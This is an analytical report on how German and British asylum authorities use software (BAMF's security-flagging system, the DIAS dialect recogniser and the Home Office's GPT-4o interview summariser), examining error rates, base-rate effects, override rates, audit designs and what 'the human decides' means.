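If no explanation is necessary, *c* is zero and the caseworker rejects any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If explaining is a fifth as burdensome as a mistake, the caseworker has to be more than 60 per cent sure the recommendation is wrong to reject it. *L* is the burden of a mistake on the caseworker, not on the migrant. Someone who rarely hears about mistakes may attach little weight to them, and if *c* reaches 80 per cent of *L*, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. Real caseworkers do not calculate like this, and they may fear one kind of mistake more than the other. But extra effort should matter most in doubtful cases, where human review could do the most good.

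A caseworker who rejects a recommendation must also make sure that IPIC does not take in the case again for the same recommendation. Privacy International also pointed out that staff have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. This is weaker evidence of pressure to accept, because the Home Office may have had another reason for allowing more time.

The Home Office could defend this requirement by arguing that explanations show developers where a business rule fails. That is a reasonable aim, but a wrongly accepted recommendation is also a failure, and officers don't have to explain why they accepted it. If officers had to give a short reason whether they accepted or rejected a recommendation, developers would learn more and neither option would be easier than the other.

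The government's account of the German flagging system does not mention officers having to give a written reason for any of the three ratings. Officers may still find some choices easier than others. Dismissing a flag ends the matter, whereas a proposal leads to a further check and perhaps to questions from the central security unit. An officer in a hurry therefore has a reason to dismiss, while one afraid of overlooking a threat has a reason to report. It is not known which reason is stronger.

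IPIC also differs in that its recommendations help determine whose file a caseworker opens next, so anyone the rules leave out may get no attention at all. BAMF's officers have to deal with every applicant's claim anyway, and the software selects passages within a record they already have. They are better placed to notice what it has left out, provided they read the record.

### Four meanings of "the human decides"

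In its 2023 answer, the government says that the case officer decides whether to propose a report and is responsible for that decision, and that flags are never the sole basis for a report. People often shorten such assurances to "the human decides", which can mean that a person signs, that she could have chosen otherwise, that she formed an independent view, or that she is accountable for the result. An official can meet one of these conditions without the others.

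A person signs a proposal if it has no effect until she approves it. The German workflow meets this condition because a case officer must submit each proposal and the central security unit must confirm it. An officer would also meet it if she rated every flag "helpful and reportable" without reading anything.

A case officer could have chosen otherwise if she had another option and the authority to use it. BAMF's officers formally have this freedom, because they can dismiss a flag, add a passage or propose a report that the software did not suggest. IPIC's caseworkers have some of this freedom, since they can reject a recommendation if they explain why. The rules and the screen show which options exist, but an option that takes twenty minutes may not help much if the officer has only five.

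A case officer has formed an independent view if she considered the relevant facts and reached her own judgement, and she may well agree with the software. Suppose two officers receive the same ten flags, eight of them correct. One reads the records, confirms the eight and dismisses the other two. The other confirms all ten without reading the records. Their ratings are identical for the eight correct flags, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that an officer has stopped thinking. To tell the two apart, BAMF would have to look at the wrong flags, or at judgements that officers made before they saw any flags. The page shows the colours from the start, so it does not collect such judgements. An officer who conducted the hearing may have formed a view before the e-mail came, but a colleague who takes over the file for the decision first sees the applicant's words in the record.

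The case officer answers for the result if she has to explain it and bear the consequences of a mistake. The government makes her responsible for deciding what is reportable. But a mistake may begin with the interpreter, a badly chosen key term or the model, and the central security unit may have confirmed it. The officer controls none of these. She may have to answer for a report even if she never formed a view herself. If she passes the file on, the colleague who reads it most carefully may have no responsibility for the report.

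## How many flags are wrong and how many facts are missed

BAMF has never published an error rate for the German flagging system, and the government says the office does not record one. The public figures count only the security reports that leave BAMF. They show roughly how much information the office passes on, but they include every report, whether or not anyone needed it.

### The published counts

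In November 2023 the German government gave the total number of reports BAMF had made to all security authorities. In March 2026 it listed the transmissions to each of the four federal agencies.

| Year | All reports (2023 answer) | BfV | BND | BKA | MAD | Four agencies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | – | 41 | 86 | 1 | – |
| 2018 | 14,769 | – | 89 | 61 | 0 | – |
| 2019 | 11,563 | – | 680 | 511 | 1 | – |
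| 2020 | 8,655 | – | 1,269 | 1,074 | 5 | – |
| 2021 | 6,274 | – | 968 | 929 | 4 | – |
| 2022 | 7,901 | 1,219 | 1,338 | 1,107 | 6 | 3,670 |
| 2023 | 7,225 (to 30 September) | 1,317 | 1,093 | 1,694 | 4 | 4,108 |
| 2024 | – | 1,665 | 1,523 | 2,151 | 3 | 5,342 |
| 2025 | – | 2,125 | 1,616 | 4,224 | 1 | 7,966 |
| 2026 (to 25 February) | – | 173 | 175 | 456 | 0 | 804 |

The BfV column begins in 2022 because members of parliament asked only about the years since then.

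The total number of BAMF reports in the 2023 answer fell by 58 per cent between 2018 and 2021. Asylum decisions fell by only 31 per cent in the same period, so a smaller caseload explains at most part of the decline. BAMF may have become more selective after the BfV complained about irrelevant information, but the government gave no reason. By 2023 the number had risen again, and BAMF made more reports in the first nine months of that year than in all of 2021.

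Transmissions to the BfV rose by 74 per cent from 2022 to 2025, but BAMF also decided far more claims in 2025. Transmissions per 1,000 decisions rose by only 28 per cent, from 5.3 to 6.8.

The BKA figure grew much faster and nearly doubled in 2025 alone. The German news site netzpolitik.org pointed out in its 2026 article *BAMF* that asylum applications fell from 250,945 to 168,548 that year. BAMF's decisions, which may be a better comparison because many concern applications from earlier years, rose by 3 per cent. Neither change explains the jump, and neither does the introduction of the software in the branch offices, which BAMF had completed by January 2024. BAMF may have added key terms or lowered a threshold, the BKA may have asked for more, or applicants may have had more crimes to describe. Officers may also have confirmed more wrong flags. Someone would have to check a sample of the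 reports to find out whether the BKA received nearly twice as much useful information or mostly more work.

### A conflict between the two answers

In 2023 the government said BAMF did not record whether the flagging system had found the matter covered in a report. In 2026, when members of parliament asked how many reports were based on flags, the government referred them to its figures, which it presented as an evaluation of the system.

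BAMF probably counted all the reports that officers submitted through the system's interface, with or without a flag. The early figures fit this explanation. The 2026 answer lists 150 transmissions to the BND, BKA and MAD in 2018, when the software was still a pilot, but BAMF made 14,769 reports in total that year. The 150 does not include transmissions to the BfV, which is unlikely to have received nearly all the others, since it received 4,787 in 2016–17. The database probably contained only the reports from the pilot.

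Some of the gap may exist because the figures cover reports to different recipients. The 2023 answer refers to "the security authorities" without listing them, so its total could include reports to the federal police or the police forces of the German states. BAMF may also count a report twice if the report goes to two agencies. It is unclear from the published answers whether either explanation is correct.

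If the 2026 figures come from the interface, part of the growth up to 2024 happened only because more branch offices began to use it. In that case, the rise in transmissions to the BfV from 1,219 in 2022 is a poor measure of how much more BAMF reported, and an even worse measure of how much the flags contributed.

Nobody can work out how accurate the flags are from these figures either. All 2,125 transmissions to the BfV in 2025 could have been useful, or only a few. Only the BfV could say how many were, and it still doesn't record this.

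### No error rate and no evaluation

Members of parliament asked for the system's error rate in 2023. The government replied that only staff can report a passage and that BAMF therefore records no error rate for the AI itself. There was no scientific evaluation either. In January 2025 BAMF gave Mrkaja much the same answer and added that it considered independent monitoring unnecessary. In March 2026 members of parliament asked what share of the flagged content was correct, and the government again said it had no statistics. It put other parts of that answer in a classified annex but not this one, which suggests that the figure does not exist rather than that it is secret.

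The Bundesrechnungshof found a similar gap in BAMF's digital projects generally. BAMF's process handbook lacked information on risks, performance figures and controls. BAMF did not check whether some projects had succeeded, so it could not say how much its software had sped up the asylum procedure. This criticism concerns speed and cost more than accuracy, but an office that does not check whether its software saves time is unlikely to have checked in detail whether the flags are right.

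The government's reasoning is partly sound. If officers dismiss every wrong flag, the only harm is a few lost minutes. But without a count, nobody knows whether they do, and when the software misses a passage, officers have no flag to check. BAMF also does not apply this reasoning everywhere. It measures a recognition rate for its dialect software, although officers are supposed to treat that result, too, as only a hint.

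Experts raised the same problem at a parliamentary hearing on the government's AI bill in November 2026. According to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zu KI in der Migrationsverwaltung umstritten* (2026), Yana Gospodinova of the Catholic welfare organisation Caritas argued that every AI makes mistakes, that a final human decision is not enough and that authorities need reliable controls. Franziska Görlitz of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, wanted AI allowed only where it brings real improvements. To find out whether flags do, BAMF would have to compare reporting with and without them.

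BAMF told Mrkaja that the system learns from officers' feedback. Feedback can improve the software but does not replace a test. If an officer confirms a wrong flag, the software becomes more likely to flag similar passages.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that BAMF holds 100,000 hearings and that 2 per cent of the records, or 2,000, contain a reportable fact. The software flags 90 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the others. For simplicity, each record has at most one flag. All these figures are invented.

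The software then correctly flags 1,800 of the 2,000 reportable records and misses 200. It also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 harmless records. Only 27 per cent of the 6,700 flags are correct, even though the software correctly classifies 90 per cent of the reportable records and 95 per cent of each kind of harmless record.

The reason is that harmless records are so much more common. Let *b* be the share of records with a reportable fact, *r* the share of these that the software flags, and *w* the share of harmless records that it flags. Then

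share of correct flags = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

With the figures above, the share of flags that are correct is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27 per cent. If 10 per cent of the records contained a reportable fact, the share would be 67 per cent. If only 0.5 per cent did, it would be 8 per cent. Statisticians call *b* the base rate.

The same software can therefore be much more reliable for one officer than for another. One officer mainly hears people from a country at war, where the base rate might be 10 per cent, and two in three of her flags are correct. Her colleague hears people from a peaceful country with a base rate of 0.5 per cent, and only one in twelve of his flags is correct. He may conclude that the software is useless and start dismissing its flags without reading them, including the few that are correct.

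A base rate of 2 per cent is plausible, since BAMF made 2.6 transmissions to the four agencies for every 100 asylum decisions in 2025. The comparison is rough, because one hearing can lead to several transmissions and nobody knows how many reportable facts BAMF overlooked.

Even so, flags that are mostly wrong can save work. In this example, an officer would have to read 50 records on average to find one with a reportable fact if she opened them at random, but fewer than four if she opened only flagged ones. To make half of the flags correct without missing more reportable facts, BAMF would have to reduce the share of harmless records that the software flags from 5 to 1.8 per cent.

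Overall accuracy is misleading here. The software classifies 94.9 per cent of the 100,000 records correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 98 per cent and miss every reportable fact.

### What an override rate can measure

The override rate is the share of flags that officers reject. BAMF could calculate it from the ratings officers already enter, but the government has not published any such rate. A high rate would not necessarily prove that officers examine the flags critically.

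In the earlier example of 6,700 flags, careful officers reject 80 per cent of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the correct ones. They propose 2,600 reports, of which 1,620, or 62 per cent, are correct. Hurried officers reject only 40 per cent of the wrong flags and 5 per cent of the correct ones. They propose 4,650 reports, of which 1,710, or 37 per cent, are correct. The careful officers override 61 per cent of the flags and the hurried ones 31 per cent, so in this comparison the higher override rate goes with a larger share of correct reports.

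Two further cases show why the rejection rate alone is not enough. Some officers could reject 61 per cent of the flags at random, or BAMF could give the careful officers better software that flags 1 per cent of the harmless records instead of 5.

| Case | Override rate | Proposed reports | Correct proposals | Reportable facts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officers | 61% | 2,600 | 62% | 180 |
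| Hurried officers | 31% | 4,650 | 37% | 90 |
| Random rejection | 61% | 2,600 | 27% | about 1,100 |
| Careful officers, better software | 35% | 1,816 | 89% | 180 |

The careful officers and the officers who reject flags at random have the same override rate and propose the same number of reports, but the random group loses about six times as many reportable facts. With better software, the careful officers' override rate falls almost to the hurried officers' rate, although the careful officers work exactly as before. A manager who set a target for the override rate could punish careful officers for having fewer wrong flags to reject.

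The hurried officers reject less of everything, so they let through 2,940 wrong proposals, compared with 980 under the careful officers, but they also reject fewer reportable facts. The police might prefer that, though the people named in the wrong proposals probably would not. How to weigh a wrong report against a lost one is a policy question, and BAMF can only answer it sensibly if it knows how many there are of each.

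The central security unit's check raises the share of correct reports. If its staff stop half of the wrong proposals and none of the correct ones, 77 per cent of the reports that leave BAMF are correct when officers are careful, and 54 per cent when they are hurried. But hurried officers send the unit 4,650 proposals instead of 2,600, which leaves it less time for each. In every case, the 200 records that the software missed go unreported unless an officer notices the fact herself.

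An override rate can still serve as a warning. If one officer confirms 60 flags in a row while colleagues with similar cases reject most of theirs, a supervisor has good reason to reread some of that officer's records to see whether the confirmations were wrong.

### Reading records without flags

To estimate how much the software misses, BAMF would have to read unflagged records, of which the example has 93,300. If trained staff read 1,000 randomly chosen ones in full and found a reportable fact in three, or 0.3 per cent, that would suggest about 280 misses among all unflagged records. The true number in the example is 200.

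Because the sample contained only three missed records, the estimate is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.87 per cent, or roughly 60 to 815 missed records. If the true rate were at the lower end, a sample of this size would contain three or more such records only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare. The audit therefore could not establish whether the software is very good or mediocre. Given its 1,800 correct flags, the software would have found 97 per cent of reportable records if it missed 60, but 69 per cent if it missed 815.

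If BAMF found no missed records in the sample, it could rule out only a miss rate above about 0.3 per cent, so as many as 280 records could still have been missed.

A larger sample narrows the interval. If staff read 10,000 records and find 30 reportable facts, the estimate is still 0.3 per cent, but the interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.43 per cent, or from 190 to 400 records. If each record takes half an hour, the smaller audit takes 500 hours and the larger one 5,000. Divided among BAMF's 146 special officers for security, that is about three and a half hours each for the smaller audit and 34 for the larger. This is a noticeable amount of work in an office with a backlog, but a modest amount for a system that had cost 38.3 million euros by 2024.

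BAMF could also sample two groups of unflagged records separately, because the software can distinguish records in which the models rejected every window from those in which the dictionaries found no key term. Suppose there are 13,300 records with rejected windows and 80,000 without a key term, and staff read 500 from each group. If they find five misses among the records with rejected windows, that would suggest about 130 in the whole group, and BAMF would know that it has to improve the models. If they find none in the 500 records without a key term, as many as 480 misses could still remain among the 80,000. BAMF would have to read more of these records, because it has no other way to detect a gap in a dictionary.

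The readers in an audit also make mistakes, and because few records are reportable, even a low error rate can distort the result. If they wrongly judged 0.3 per cent of harmless records to be reportable, they would report about three finds per 1,000 even if the software had missed nothing. BAMF could correct this with little work by having a second person check the few finds. Catching what the readers overlook is harder, because someone would have to reread the remaining records. The readers also need a common standard for what the intelligence services want to know, or the audit will partly measure disagreement among them.

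Wrong flags are much easier to measure than missed passages, because they are common. Staff could read 300 flagged records in 150 hours. If they judged 27 per cent of the flags to be correct, the confidence interval would run only from about 22 to 32 per cent. BAMF could therefore produce a useful figure for wrong flags quickly, even if it put off the longer search for missed passages.

### Test cases and blind second readings

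BAMF can also test the software on records that its staff have made up. They could describe the shooting at the pharmacist's checkpoint in ten ways, for example with the standard word for a militia, with a local nickname, in a short summary, or with the date given half a page earlier. Because they know which passages are reportable, they can count the misses immediately. They could repeat the test after every change to a dictionary or model to see whether it made the system worse.

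Writing convincing test records takes time, and the writers will mostly think of problems they already know. They may also choose unusually difficult wording, so 20 misses in 100 test cases does not mean that the software misses 20 per cent of reportable facts in real hearings. Test cases are better for comparing two versions of the software than for estimating how often it fails in daily work.

Supervisors could also give officers invented test records containing deliberate wrong flags. If officers confirmed 80 of 200 such flags, BAMF would know that they confirm roughly 33 to 47 per cent of wrong flags of this kind. BAMF cannot get that figure from an ordinary override rate, because nobody has established which flags were wrong. But the tests take up officers' working time, and officers who recognise a test will read more carefully than usual. BAMF would also have to keep invented reports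 from reaching the police, and it should not plant wrong flags in real applicants' files.

In a blind second reading, another trained officer reads a real record without seeing the flags or her colleague's ratings and marks everything she considers reportable. BAMF then compares her marks with the flags and ratings. She may find passages that both the software and the first officer overlooked, and she may leave a passage unmarked where the first officer confirmed a wrong flag. A third person has to settle the disagreements, because the first officer conducted the hearing and may have understood something that the written record does not make clear.

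This method takes the most staff time per record, because someone whom BAMF also needs for asylum decisions has to read the whole record. It is also the only one of these checks that could show how the flags change officers' judgement. BAMF could give the same records to two groups of readers and show the flags to only one. If the group with flags proposed more reports about harmless passages, the wrong flags would be the likely cause. If it also overlooked more of the unmarked facts, BAMF would know that the flags had drawn attention away from the rest of the record.

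## Dialect analysis in Germany and interview summaries in Britain

BAMF has no error rate for its flags, but it measures how often its dialect software, DIAS ("Dialektidentifizierungsassistent"), recognises the right dialect. Case officers use the result as a clue to where an applicant comes from. In Britain, the Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for its caseworkers. Both governments call these outputs aids and say that a person decides. A flag is easier to check than a dialect result or a summary, because the case officer can read the text around it.

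### How DIAS works

BAMF normally takes a speech sample when the applicant lodges the claim, before the hearing. It may do so only if the applicant has no identity documents and is older than 14 (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, *Registration of the asylum application*, 2026). According to the question answered in the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2022), the applicant describes a picture over the telephone for about two minutes in their native language. The software compares the recording with models of several dialects and calculates how probable each one is. BAMF puts a report with these probabilities in the file.

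A hypothetical report might give 62 per cent for Levantine Arabic, 25 per cent for Iraqi and 13 per cent for the other dialects together. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so even a result of 100 per cent would not distinguish a Syrian from a Lebanese applicant. The probability also refers only to the dialect, not to whether the applicant is telling the truth about their country.

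DIAS covers five groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf). BAMF added Dari, Persian and Pashto in July 2022 and planned a Kurdish model. The German government left Pashto out of its list of languages in November 2023 without explanation, although Riemer and colleagues found Pashto in BAMF's internal guidelines from January 2023. If the software recognises none of its languages, the report contains the words "other language" or "other dialect".

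BAMF licenses the underlying software from the company Nuance. Most of the training recordings came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, an American archive of language data, and a few from the crowd-work company Clickworker. BAMF added its own anonymised Arabic samples. In 2022 the models had been trained on 6,680 recordings of Levantine Arabic but only 1,158 of Iraqi Arabic and 614 of Dari. By August of that year DIAS had cost about four million euros.

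### What the recognition rate means

For Arabic dialects, the recognition rate was about 80 per cent from 2017 to 2020, 85 per cent in 2022 and 87 per cent in 2023. The new models started at 73 per cent for Dari and Persian and at 78 per cent for Pashto. The German government attributes the improvement in Arabic to further training, but it has not described the recordings that BAMF uses to measure these rates. If they contain mainly typical speakers, the software will probably do worse with an applicant who has lived in several countries or whose parents spoke different dialects. The members of parliament who asked about DIAS in 2022 cited linguists who say that people's speech can change during their lives and that dialect boundaries only partly follow national borders.

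BAMF staff also record whether each report supports what the applicant said about their origin. The government warns that these figures have limited reliability because staff enter them by hand.

| Period | Uses of DIAS | Reports that did not support the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,923 | 21% |
| 2021 | 15,052 | 22% |
| 2022 | 29,632 | 22% |
| First half of 2023 | 22,947 | 19% |
| First half of 2024 | 2,431 | 9% |

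The last row comes from Riemer and colleagues, who updated their account in June 2026 but give no later figures. They don't explain why BAMF used the software 89 per cent less often than a year earlier. First-time asylum applications fell by only 30 per cent in 2024.

An unsupportive report can mean that the applicant lied or that the software was wrong. Suppose that the software recognises the true origin 87 per cent of the time, and that 87 per cent of false claims get an unsupportive report. If 8 per cent of applicants make a false claim, 19 per cent of all reports are unsupportive, which matches the share in early 2023. About 63 per cent of these unsupportive reports concern people who told the truth. The real share could be quite different, because the 87 per cent applies only to Arabic and comes from tests. But an officer who knew only the recognition rate might wrongly assume that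 87 per cent of unsupportive reports concern false claims.

The figure for 2024 does not fit this calculation. With a recognition rate of 87 per cent, 13 per cent of reports would be unsupportive even if every applicant told the truth, yet staff recorded only 9 per cent as unsupportive. The models may have improved, or BAMF may have tested more people from countries where the models work well. Staff may also have counted a report as supportive when the claimed dialect was a close second in the results.

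The results differ greatly by nationality. In the first half of 2022, 72 per cent of the reports on Yemenis and 71 per cent of those on Sudanese did not support the applicant, compared with 3 per cent for Moroccans and 4 per cent for Algerians. A year earlier, the figure for Yemenis was 9 per cent. These figures may come from very few people. For 2020, the Bundesregierung gave no result for Yemenis because there were fewer than ten cases, although they accounted for about 50 uses of the software. The 2022 figure, 72.2 per cent before rounding, could mean 13 of 18 reports, and the 8.7 per cent in 2021 could mean 2 of 23. Even with such small numbers, the jump is unlikely to be due to chance. BAMF's retraining of its Arabic models in 2021 may explain it, but the applicants may also have come from different regions.

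For Syrians, who accounted for half of all uses, the share was 29 per cent, although the Levantine model had by far the most training recordings of the five Arabic models. Syrians had good prospects of protection at the time, so people from other countries had a reason to claim to be Syrian. But Syria also has several dialects, and in the east many people speak much like their neighbours in Iraq. The figures do not separate these two explanations.

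### How a dialect result changes the hearing

The German government wrote in 2022 that a DIAS result can neither confirm nor refute a stated origin and has no value as proof. BAMF's own instructions once went further. Its internal directive on asylum procedures, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, stated that a speech sample could help verify or "falsify" the country of origin. One aim in BAMF's *Dienstanweisung für das AVS* was to make asylum decisions more valid by testing whether applicants' statements were plausible. In reply to concerns about over-reliance, BAMF told Riemer and colleagues that its guidelines forbid officers to grant or refuse protection based on the result alone.

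The result can still affect the decision, because the officer has it before the hearing and uses it to prepare specific questions about the applicant's origin. Suppose the report on a farmer from eastern Syria points to Iraqi Arabic. The officer asks him about the nearest market town, the colour of the local buses and the name of the school. A Syrian from Damascus whose report supports his stated origin might get none of these questions.

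The questions give the farmer a chance to clear up the mistake with an interpreter present. The pharmacist does not have that chance when the software flags her record after the hearing. But the questions also give him more opportunities to make mistakes. If a truthful person has a 3 per cent chance of getting any one question wrong, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 20 extra questions is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. The decision might then mention only that he did not know the name of the school, and a reader would not realise that he was asked because of the software.

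The officer also cannot easily check whether the software was right. She can listen to the recording, but that won't help her unless she knows Arabic dialects well. The interpreter may recognise the dialect but need not be trained to identify dialects. If serious doubts remain after the hearing, BAMF can in exceptional cases order a report from a language expert, who works with a new recording. BAMF does not count these reports. It could compare them with the DIAS results to see how often the software and the experts disagree in difficult cases.

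### How the British tool summarises an interview

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool produces short summaries of interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The summaries are meant to help caseworkers refamiliarise themselves with a case before they decide it. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group and a SOAS University of London researcher, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each transcript.

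A model of this kind does not normally pick out the most important sentences and copy them. It writes new text, one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next word is, given the prompt, the transcript and the part of the summary it has already written. If *x* stands for the prompt and transcript together, the probability of a whole summary with the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is

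*P*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *x*) = *P*(*w*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*w*₂ | *x*, *w*₁) × … × *P*(*w*ₙ | *x*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

The calculation includes no separate check that each statement in the summary occurs in the transcript or that nothing important is missing. Developers train models to produce faithful summaries, and the prompt may ask for particular points such as dates and the reason for fleeing. Both make mistakes less common but don't eliminate them.

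Suppose the pharmacist had claimed asylum in Britain and the model produced this summary: "The claimant travelled to the capital with her sister. Militia members stopped their bus and shot two students." In the interview, she said the men took two students off the bus and she then heard shots. The summary turns this into a shooting she never claimed to have seen. If she later says she does not know what happened to the students, a caseworker who remembers only the summary may think she has changed her story.

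The summary also leaves out that she recognised the commander as a former neighbour. This may be the most important fact in her claim, because he may recognise her too if she returns. Both sentences of the summary read well, and neither gives the caseworker reason to suspect that something is missing.

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the tool in two decision-making units, which the ministry chose because they were available. The pilot had two phases of eight weeks each. From May to June 2024, 60 decision-makers used the summaries and 15 worked without them for comparison. From September to October, 45 used the summaries and 15 did not. Participants logged 334 cases with a summary and 95 without. The Home Office also surveyed users and interviewed eleven of them.

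Users saved an average of 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, per transcript review, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 minutes with it. Users reported these times themselves, and the Home Office acknowledges that the two units may not be typical. The evaluation also does not mention the time specialists spent checking the summaries.

These technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could see it, and removed the 9 per cent they found to be inaccurate or lacking information. The pilot therefore could not show how many of the removed summaries the decision-makers would have recognised as flawed. It is also unknown how many flaws the specialists overlooked.

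Even after this check, 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. In the survey, 77 per cent said that a summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65 per cent wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42 per cent thought it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office based its survey results on 26 responses from the first phase, because only six people answered after the second. If the 23 per cent also comes from this survey, it represents six people. *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, an article on the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site Context, wrongly reported that fewer than half of the users found the information "correct". The 42 per cent figure concerned the amount of information.

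The Home Office also had reviewers assess a sample of decisions, whose size it did not publish, and found a similar share satisfactory in both groups. None of the recorded reasons for an unsatisfactory decision involved the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but it is only weak evidence about bad summaries, since the specialists had already removed the ones they recognised. The reviewers would also have had to compare the summary with the transcript to discover that an omission had led to a wrong decision.

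The Home Office interviewed users to find out whether they relied too heavily on the tool. None believed that the summary had influenced their decision or could do so. But users who do not know that the summary omitted a fact cannot report that the omission influenced them.

### Rollout without a new evaluation

The Home Office planned to introduce the tool across the asylum system by January 2026, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. In *Asylum*, a written answer to parliament of 13 April, the minister Norris (2026) wrote that the rollout was due later that month. On 20 April he listed the tool among those "in use" but also wrote that it had not yet been rolled out operationally. In his answer of 28 April, he wrote that the tool had become operational the day before.

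The 2025 evaluation had recommended fixing the known limitations first, monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages and fully evaluating the tool after deployment. When a member of parliament asked about error rates in April 2026, Norris gave only the figures from the 2024 pilot. A week later, the Home Office was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback. The ministry says it regularly evaluates its asylum tools and plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relayed a Guardian report. The pilot therefore remains the main public evidence on the tool's accuracy.

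Norris was also asked how the Home Office prevents inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. He replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that regular quality checks include whether they have considered all the documents submitted. He did not say whether specialists still check each summary, as they did in the pilot. If the tool still produces flawed summaries at the pilot's rate and nobody removes them, caseworkers will receive 90 flawed summaries in every 1,000. Nobody knows how many of these caseworkers would notice. If they notice two thirds, 30 will go uncorrected, and if they notice one third, 60 will.

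The Home Office's other tool, Asylum Policy Search (APS), finds and summarises official information about conditions in applicants' home countries. It has been in full use since July 2025, according to Alsherif and Deen. In a pilot with 50 users and a comparison group of 30, it saved 37 minutes per case. Users found it provided enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries. The references make its answers easier to check than the interview summaries, which contained none in the pilot because the designers wanted to keep the technology simple.

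German courts have also begun to use AI summaries. taz's *Rationalisierung von Asylverfahren* (2026) reported that judges in Baden-Württemberg and Schleswig-Holstein use an assistant called Ada to summarise asylum files. Leonie Melk of Schleswig-Holstein's refugee council fears that Ada will overlook reasons for protection because it does not recognise every way of describing political persecution. The state's justice ministry promised a review in 2026, mainly of processing times and workload. Such a review could show that Ada saves time without showing whether it omits facts.

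### The arguments for and against the British tools

The Home Office justifies its tools by pointing to the length of transcripts and the number of people waiting. At the end of 2024, 90,686 cases were awaiting an initial decision, and most applicants waited at least six months. Delay harms people who need protection and costs the government money. A caseworker who has read 50 pages may also forget a fact near the beginning, and a good summary could remind her of it. The Home Office argues that its tools cannot replace human judgement because caseworkers cannot use them alone to decide a claim and must read the underlying material.

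Martha Dark of the British campaign group Foxglove told Context that a human decision remains risky if the person relies on an inaccurate summary. In a January 2026 policy paper, Open Rights Group adds that summarising always leaves something out. It also criticises the Home Office for not showing whether the 9 per cent of summaries that were rejected came disproportionately from certain nationalities, languages or complicated cases. This is a serious gap, because the overall rate could conceal a much higher one for people whose interviews depend on poor interpreting.

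Other parts of the paper are less convincing. It says no research shows a productivity gain in this setting, although the pilot provides weak evidence of one. It also predicts that the tools will reinforce high refusal rates but offers no data. In the pilot, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but conceded that the numbers were too small to test every group.

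The two sides also disagree about how much checking caseworkers must do. Alsherif and Deen say caseworkers do not have to verify the output against the original material, whereas Norris says they must read all the evidence. Both can be true, because a caseworker may read the transcript as required without comparing it with the summary. Her memory of the summary may also influence what she notices. Alsherif and Deen want both tools suspended, and according to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), they are likely unlawful.

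The duty to read everything also makes the time saving harder to explain. Caseworkers may read faster once they know what a case is about, and they may also skim passages that the summary seems to cover. The pilot recorded how long they took but not what they read, so its results cannot separate the two effects.

Caseworkers under pressure have more reason to skim. EIN, a British information service on immigration law, reported on an official inspection of asylum casework between June and December 2025. The inspectors found that the quality of decisions had fallen to an "unacceptable level", partly because managers focused on productivity. The Home Office rolled out the interview summaries later, so they cannot have caused this decline, but they came into an organisation that was already struggling to combine speed with care.

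Human work without AI is not a reliable standard of comparison. ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom* cites an audit that found significant or disqualifying errors in 42 per cent of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025. It also cites the UN refugee agency's finding that interviewers sometimes failed to establish key facts, and even a perfect summary of such an interview would lack those facts.

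### Checking a flag, a summary and a dialect score

When the software flags what the pharmacist said about the checkpoint, the case officer can read the pharmacist's translated words directly above and below the flag. If the flag is wrong, reading a few lines is often enough to show that. If the software has failed to flag the neighbour, the officer may overlook him too, but she can still find him by reading the record, because the software has not changed or removed the sentence that mentions him.

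How much a caseworker must read to correct a summary depends on the kind of mistake. If she doubts that the militia "shot two students", she can search the transcript for "students" and correct the sentence in a minute. She cannot search for the neighbour, because she does not know he exists. To find him she has to read the whole transcript, which is the work the summary was supposed to shorten. Page references would help her verify what the summary contains but not find what it omits.

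An officer cannot check a dialect score from the file, however long they spend reading, because no passage in it shows whether the software classified the farmer's speech correctly. His documents or answers may support his stated origin, but an officer who trusts the score may suspect that he has memorised the answers. Only someone who knows the dialect can independently check the classification.

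Errors by these tools also have different consequences for the applicant. If the software fails to flag the neighbour, BAMF may not report him to the police, but the pharmacist's full account is still available for her protection claim. If a British summary omits the neighbour, the caseworker may overlook why she needs protection. A wrong dialect score can cast doubt on the farmer's entire account, because he cannot show that he is in danger in Syria if BAMF does not believe he comes from there.

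To test dialect scores, BAMF would therefore have to compare the software's results with reliable evidence of origin, such as passports that applicants hand in later. Rereading complete hearing records, the test for missed passages, would not work here. The Home Office could test its summaries by giving caseworkers the ones that specialists removed in 2024, together with the transcripts and the usual time limits, and counting how many of the mistakes the caseworkers find.

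## Evidence on whether officials follow machine output

No known study tests how officials respond to flags in asylum hearing records. The closest field evidence comes from the United States, where immigration officers receive software recommendations on whether to detain people. These officers, like BAMF's case officers, are government employees who decide after a program has assessed the case. But BAMF's officers see coloured passages in a text they can read for themselves, rather than a recommendation about a person.

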